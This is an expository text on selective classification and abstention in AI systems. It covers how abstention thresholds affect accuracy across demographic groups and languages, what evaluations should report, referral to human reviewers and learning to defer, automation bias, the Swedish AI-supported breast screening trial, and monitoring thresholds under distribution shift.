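Abstention can raise overall accuracy while making a system less accurate for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this in five image and text datasets where models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. In one, a model looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

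A threshold doesn't remove such errors if the model makes them with high confidence. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 80 typical cases and 12 of 20 unusual ones. With a threshold, it answers 50 of the typical cases, 48 correctly, and 10 of the unusual ones, 5 correctly. Overall accuracy rises from 82% to 88% and accuracy on typical cases from 87.5% to 96%, but accuracy on unusual cases falls from 60% to 50%.

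Jones and colleagues found that average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but the results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy varied:

- When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy for that group fell as the model abstained more.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as overall coverage fell to half. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

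They also compared each model with a hypothetical system that gives as many right answers and as many wrong answers as the model, but chooses which ones to give without regard to group. The real models did worse than this system on the worst-off group. When they trained models to have similar accuracy across groups, abstention helped every group. This training requires group labels, which designers may not have.

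Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) later found a similar effect in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, which predicted whether people had high incomes. Abstaining on the least certain 20% of cases raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. But the share of high earners whom the system labelled as low earners fell for white men and rose for other groups, leaving a gap of 40 percentage points between white men and black women. Their own method also abstains when a prediction looks discriminatory, and it reverses some predictions that look both discriminatory and uncertain. It reduced the largest gap between groups to 20 points, with an accuracy of 80%.

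Abstention does not always widen gaps between groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that it reliably lowered error rates but had no consistent effect on two standard fairness measures, much like abstaining at random. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that tracks what students know abstained on 19–22% of cases for each gender, but its rate varied more by age, from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones.

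Recent comparisons of languages show that inequality can also appear in coverage instead of errors. *XDecideBench* (2026) set thresholds on English data for a 5% selective risk and then used them in other languages. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the risk in German and French rose to between 7.8% and 12.4%. On requests to a voice assistant, risk stayed near the target, but the models answered less often. One model answered 46.8% of requests in English and 10.8% in Swahili, a difference that selective risk alone would not reveal.

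Giving each language its own threshold does not make coverage equal. When *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) did this with a target of 5% selective risk, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher than the average for other languages.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, measured how much of a test a model could answer in 16 African languages without exceeding its own error rate in English. Seven models averaged only 7.6% of questions. This figure is optimistic because Grimbly chose the confidence thresholds using the same answers used to score them. Lower accuracy was part of the problem, but the models' confidence was also much worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English.

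It is less clear that the language itself weakens the confidence scores. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared, because the confidence scores also ranked those English answers poorly. Most of the gap remained when the questions compared were equally difficult in English, but the models still got more of them wrong in the African languages. An evaluator who reports such a gap should say which questions each group contained and how accurately the system answered them.

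### What an evaluation should report

- The number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with separate abstention rates for questions the system should and should not answer.
- Accuracy with no abstentions, so that readers can tell a better model from a better choice of when to answer.
- The risk–coverage curve, with the intended range of coverage marked and an explanation of how the evaluator handled ties. Any area needs its exact definition and range.
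- Coverage and selective risk at the intended threshold, with confidence intervals and a statement of which data the evaluator used to choose it.
- Utility at each threshold that users might want, calculated separately and compared with always answering and always abstaining.
- Accuracy with no abstentions, coverage and selective risk for each group that matters, with the number of cases in each.

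## Referring declined cases and monitoring the threshold in use

Testers can count an abstention as neither right nor wrong, but in real use someone still has to deal with the case. Abstaining passes the risk of error to the next step, and it reduces errors only if that step handles the declined cases better than the system would have.

### What can happen to a declined case

| Next step | When it suits | What can go wrong |
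|---|---|---|
| Gather more evidence | A further test could change the decision | The test takes time and money and has errors of its own |
| Use a slower or stronger method | The first method was quick and cheap | The stronger method may make the same mistakes |
| Refer the case to a person | The person knows something the system doesn't | The person may be tired, overloaded or no better at hard cases |
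| Take a safe default | One action does little harm whichever answer is right | The default is still a decision and can be wrong |
| Leave the matter open | Nothing yet depends on the answer | Delay can do harm, and open cases pile up |

Extra evidence is most useful in cases where it is most likely to change the outcome. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, explains that MRI finds more breast tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone. A Swedish trial therefore used AI to identify high-risk women among those whose mammograms looked clear. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that among these women, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high for those who had an extra MRI.

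A second check can allow some declined answers to be released. Aksu shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. For the 30 cases at 0.60 in the 100-case example, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If a check passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the odds for an answer that passes rise to 6.75 to 1, a probability of 0.87. The check would release about 16 right answers and 2 wrong ones, leaving about 11 cases to refer to someone else.

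The system can also generate a new answer whenever one fails the check. But if it makes the same mistake every time, retrying only makes a wrong answer more likely to pass. If a wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing one check, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three independent checks.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) considers ranking, recommendation and triage systems that fall back on an automatic default instead of a person. A default has its own error rate. If a hospital gives antibiotics whenever its system abstains, and 12 of the 30 patients treated this way have no infection, those 12 receive a drug they don't need. Giving antibiotics by default is safe only if needless treatment does much less harm than a missed infection.

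### How reviewers' accuracy and capacity affect total error

In the 100-case example, a threshold of 0.75 gives 8 expected errors in 70 answers and declines 30 cases that the system would get right 60% of the time. If reviewers get 90% of those 30 cases right, they make 3 errors and the total is 11, compared with 20 if the system answered everything. If they get only half right, they make 15 errors and the total rises to 23. The threshold lowers the total only if reviewers get more than 60% of the declined cases right.

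The reviewers' capacity also matters. Suppose that in the time available they can examine 30 cases carefully with 90% accuracy, or rush through 60 with 75% accuracy.

| Policy | System's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total errors | Cases left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.75, reviewing 30 carefully | 8 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.90, rushing through 60 | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
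| 0.90, reviewing 30 of 60 carefully | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 cuts the system's selective risk from 11.4% to 5%, but if the reviewers rush, total errors rise from 11 to 17. The last policy has the fewest errors only because 30 cases remain unanswered. If cases keep arriving at this rate, the backlog grows by 30 for every 100 cases.

A designer should therefore choose the threshold by the accuracy of the system and the reviewers together. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, did this for photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their model scored how likely each photograph was to show an animal, and referred photographs with scores between two cut-offs. They searched for the pair of cut-offs that gave the highest combined accuracy without exceeding a cap on referrals, and settled on referring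 1% of photographs. Volunteers alone were 96.1% accurate and the model alone 97.2%, but picking whichever was right for each photograph would have raised accuracy to 99.4%.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer considers whether the person is likely to do better than the machine on a particular case, which a cut-off on the machine's confidence does not. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to refer a case when the person's probability of being right is at least as high as the probability of the machine's most likely answer.

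The difference can be large. Suppose 100 cases fall into four groups of 25.

| Group | Machine's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Cut-off at 0.75 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.92 | Machine, 1 error | Machine, 1 error |
| B | 0.80 | 0.96 | Machine, 5 errors | Person, 1 error |
| C | 0.60 | 0.88 | Person, 3 errors | Person, 3 errors |
| D | 0.60 | 0.48 | Person, 13 errors | Machine, 10 errors |

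Both policies refer 50 cases, but the cut-off leads to 22 errors, while learning to defer leads to 15. The person working alone would make 19 errors, so in this example the cut-off is worse than not using the machine.

To train such a system, the designer needs cases with both the right answer and the person's answer. In Mou and colleagues' method, the system gives a score to each possible answer and another to deferring. Training always raises the score of the right answer, and raises the score for deferring only when the person was right. The system refers a new case if the score for deferring is at least as high as every other score.

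The rule chooses the better of two answers, even if both are poor. In group D, it uses the machine's answers although 40% are wrong. A designer who wants more reliability than that still needs a threshold, and another option for cases that neither the machine nor the person can answer reliably enough.

Choosing either the machine's answer or the person's can also waste what the other knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task where the machine sees one feature of each case and the person sees another. Suppose two yes-or-no facts determine which of four equally likely answers is right, and each party knows only one of the facts. Each can narrow the answers to two and will guess right half the time. If their guesses are independent, at least one is right in 75% of cases, which is the best that choosing between them can achieve. If they shared their facts,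 they would always be right.

A person's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system uses the person's recent record to decide whether to refer the next case. In tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed ordinary learning to defer, but the people were simulated. In real use, the system would get the person's results only on cases it referred, so if it stopped referring cases to a tired radiologist, it would have no new evidence of when the radiologist had recovered.

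### How people judge cases that a machine declined

Designers often use decisions that people made without AI to estimate the benefit of referral. This assumes that people judge a case the same way after learning that a machine declined it, but two experiments show that they may not.

Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people to judge whether 80 wildlife photographs showed an animal. The model had declined all 80, but the participants did not know this. For each photograph, they saw the model's prediction, a message that the model had deferred, both, or neither. They were right 58.4% of the time with neither and 61.9% with only the message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took.

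Seeing only the model's prediction made people less accurate on photographs that the model had misjudged. They were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% on average in the other conditions. Even without seeing the prediction, people were less accurate on the photographs that the model got wrong (50.5%) than on those it got right (66.3%). A person's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on declined cases.

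In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. They judged three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw every AI prediction. For the other group, the experimenters replaced wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the words "the model defers to you".

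The table shows the results for decisions on which the AI was wrong or would have deferred.

| Condition | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction prevented the increase in unneeded treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. The clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not one. Seeing predictions for the patient's other conditions may also have drawn their attention away from the condition without a prediction. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Tiredness may explain part of that rise, since the cases without AI always came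 first.

Among clinicians who had never used such tools, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher after a deferral than without AI, while among those who had, it was 2 points higher. This suggests training may help, but the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession.

The wildlife experiment supports telling people about a deferral, while the clinical one shows that the message can change which mistakes they make. A designer should therefore test the message on the people who will receive it and count each kind of error separately. The case is stronger for hiding the machine's tentative answer, at least until the person has recorded their own.

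Referral also relies on people keeping their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths during colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop.

### A risk score in Swedish breast screening

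The largest experiment of this kind so far used an AI score to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. It randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read scans with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists saw every score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas. They made every decision about whether to recall a woman for further tests.

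This table combines the final results with the detection and workload figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
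| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers are those not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but did not show a reduction. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

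The trial tested the whole procedure, not the cut-off alone. Removing the second reader from most scans is unlikely to have increased detection by itself, so the scores and marks probably accounted for much of the gain. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to make radiologists more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more suspicious of high-risk scans. They also told the radiologists to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the AI was obviously wrong. No group had AI support with two readers for every scan, or a different cut-off, so the trial can't show whether 10 was the best cut-off.

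In an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, the score ranked scans well. The 7% of scans with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers detected. Only 6 cancers were detected among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. But these counts exclude any cancers that the single reader missed, so the later data on interval cancers were essential.

Other ways of using AI in screening need their own trials. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against pooling the Swedish results with those of a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a study of AI support for single readers, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI-assisted screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast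 cancer screening trial* (2026).

### How a threshold fails when the cases change

A threshold set on past data keeps its guarantee only while new cases resemble the old ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from 12 screening sites in London, where Google's mammography AI was run without affecting patients' care. Its threshold for recalling women had been chosen on scans from around 2016. On scans from late 2023, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

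The AI ranked scans as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold was no longer appropriate. New equipment was one likely cause. In the earlier data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer.

After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The AI's rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other, while the human rate was 4.7% at both. Only one service met the target, so a single adjustment may not be enough.

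Updating the AI can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study in Norway, found that a newer version of the AI used in the Swedish trial gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A hospital that installs the update and keeps its cut-off at 10 will therefore send a different set of scans to a second reader.

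A rise in errors is harder to notice when the scores and the abstention rate stay the same. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a week in the same proportions as the 100-case example. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers 700 and makes 80 errors. If the number of cases scored 0.60 rises, the system declines more cases, which is easy to notice. But if the cases scored 0.80 become harder and only 60% of those answers are right, the system still answers 700 but makes 140 errors, and selective risk rises from 11.4% to 20%.

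### What to monitor

The abstention rate is available immediately and takes no extra work to collect. In the weekly example, it should average 30% and, if it varies only by chance, fall between about 27% and 33% in 95% of weeks. A rate outside that range is a reason to investigate, but a stable rate does not show that the answers are still accurate.

Measuring accuracy requires an audit, in which someone checks a random sample of the accepted cases without seeing the machine's answers. The auditor can check more of the riskier cases but must then weight the results. Suppose an auditor checks 40 of the 400 answers at 0.95 and finds 2 errors, then checks 60 of the 300 at 0.80 and finds 12. The raw error rate is 14%. Weighting each group by its true size gives (400 × 5% + 300 × 20%)/700, or 11.4%.

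Without an audit, the available labels can be very misleading, because people usually check the cases the system declines and nobody checks those it accepts. In the weekly example, the system's withheld answers would be wrong 40% of the time and its accepted ones 11.4% of the time, so someone who judged the system only by the labelled cases would greatly overestimate its error rate. Retraining on those cases alone would also leave out the easy ones and every error among the accepted answers.

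For each declined case, the designer should record the answer the system withheld, the reviewer's answer, how long the case waited and what eventually happened. If the withheld answers are right more often than the reviewers' answers, the system is declining too much. This comparison needs a later outcome or an independent second opinion, because treating the reviewer's answer as correct would give every reviewer a perfect score.

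Outcomes can take years to become known. Kelly and colleagues followed women in their earlier data for 39 months to find cancers that screening had missed, so in London they had to rely on recall rates at first. Even two months of data from both services was not enough to compare groups of women. They estimate that a reliable comparison needs 10,000 to 15,000 scans per group.

### When to reset the threshold

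The designer should recheck the threshold on new labelled cases before any planned change to the model, the equipment or the population it serves. A change in the consequences of errors or the number of reviewers can also require a new threshold, even if the scores are as accurate as before.

Between planned changes, an audit can show when to act. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 10%, and an audit of 100 randomly chosen answers finds 13 errors. If the true error rate were 10%, such an audit would find at least 13 errors about 20% of the time, so the designer should check more cases. It would find 18 or more only about 1% of the time, so finding 18 is a good reason to raise the threshold at once or stop the system from answering. Someone who runs this test every week should require stronger evidence, as when trying many thresholds.

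Resetting a threshold just to restore the old abstention rate is risky. If the system declines more cases because they have become harder, lowering the threshold will restore the normal workload but let through more errors. Recall rates have the same weakness, because they should rise if more women have cancer. Kelly and colleagues found a higher rate of cancer in the weeks after they changed their threshold, which makes the two periods hard to compare.

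Moving the threshold helps only if the score still ranks cases well, as it did in London. If the score no longer ranks them well, the system should decline the affected cases until it has a better score or model, provided the reviewers have time to take them.
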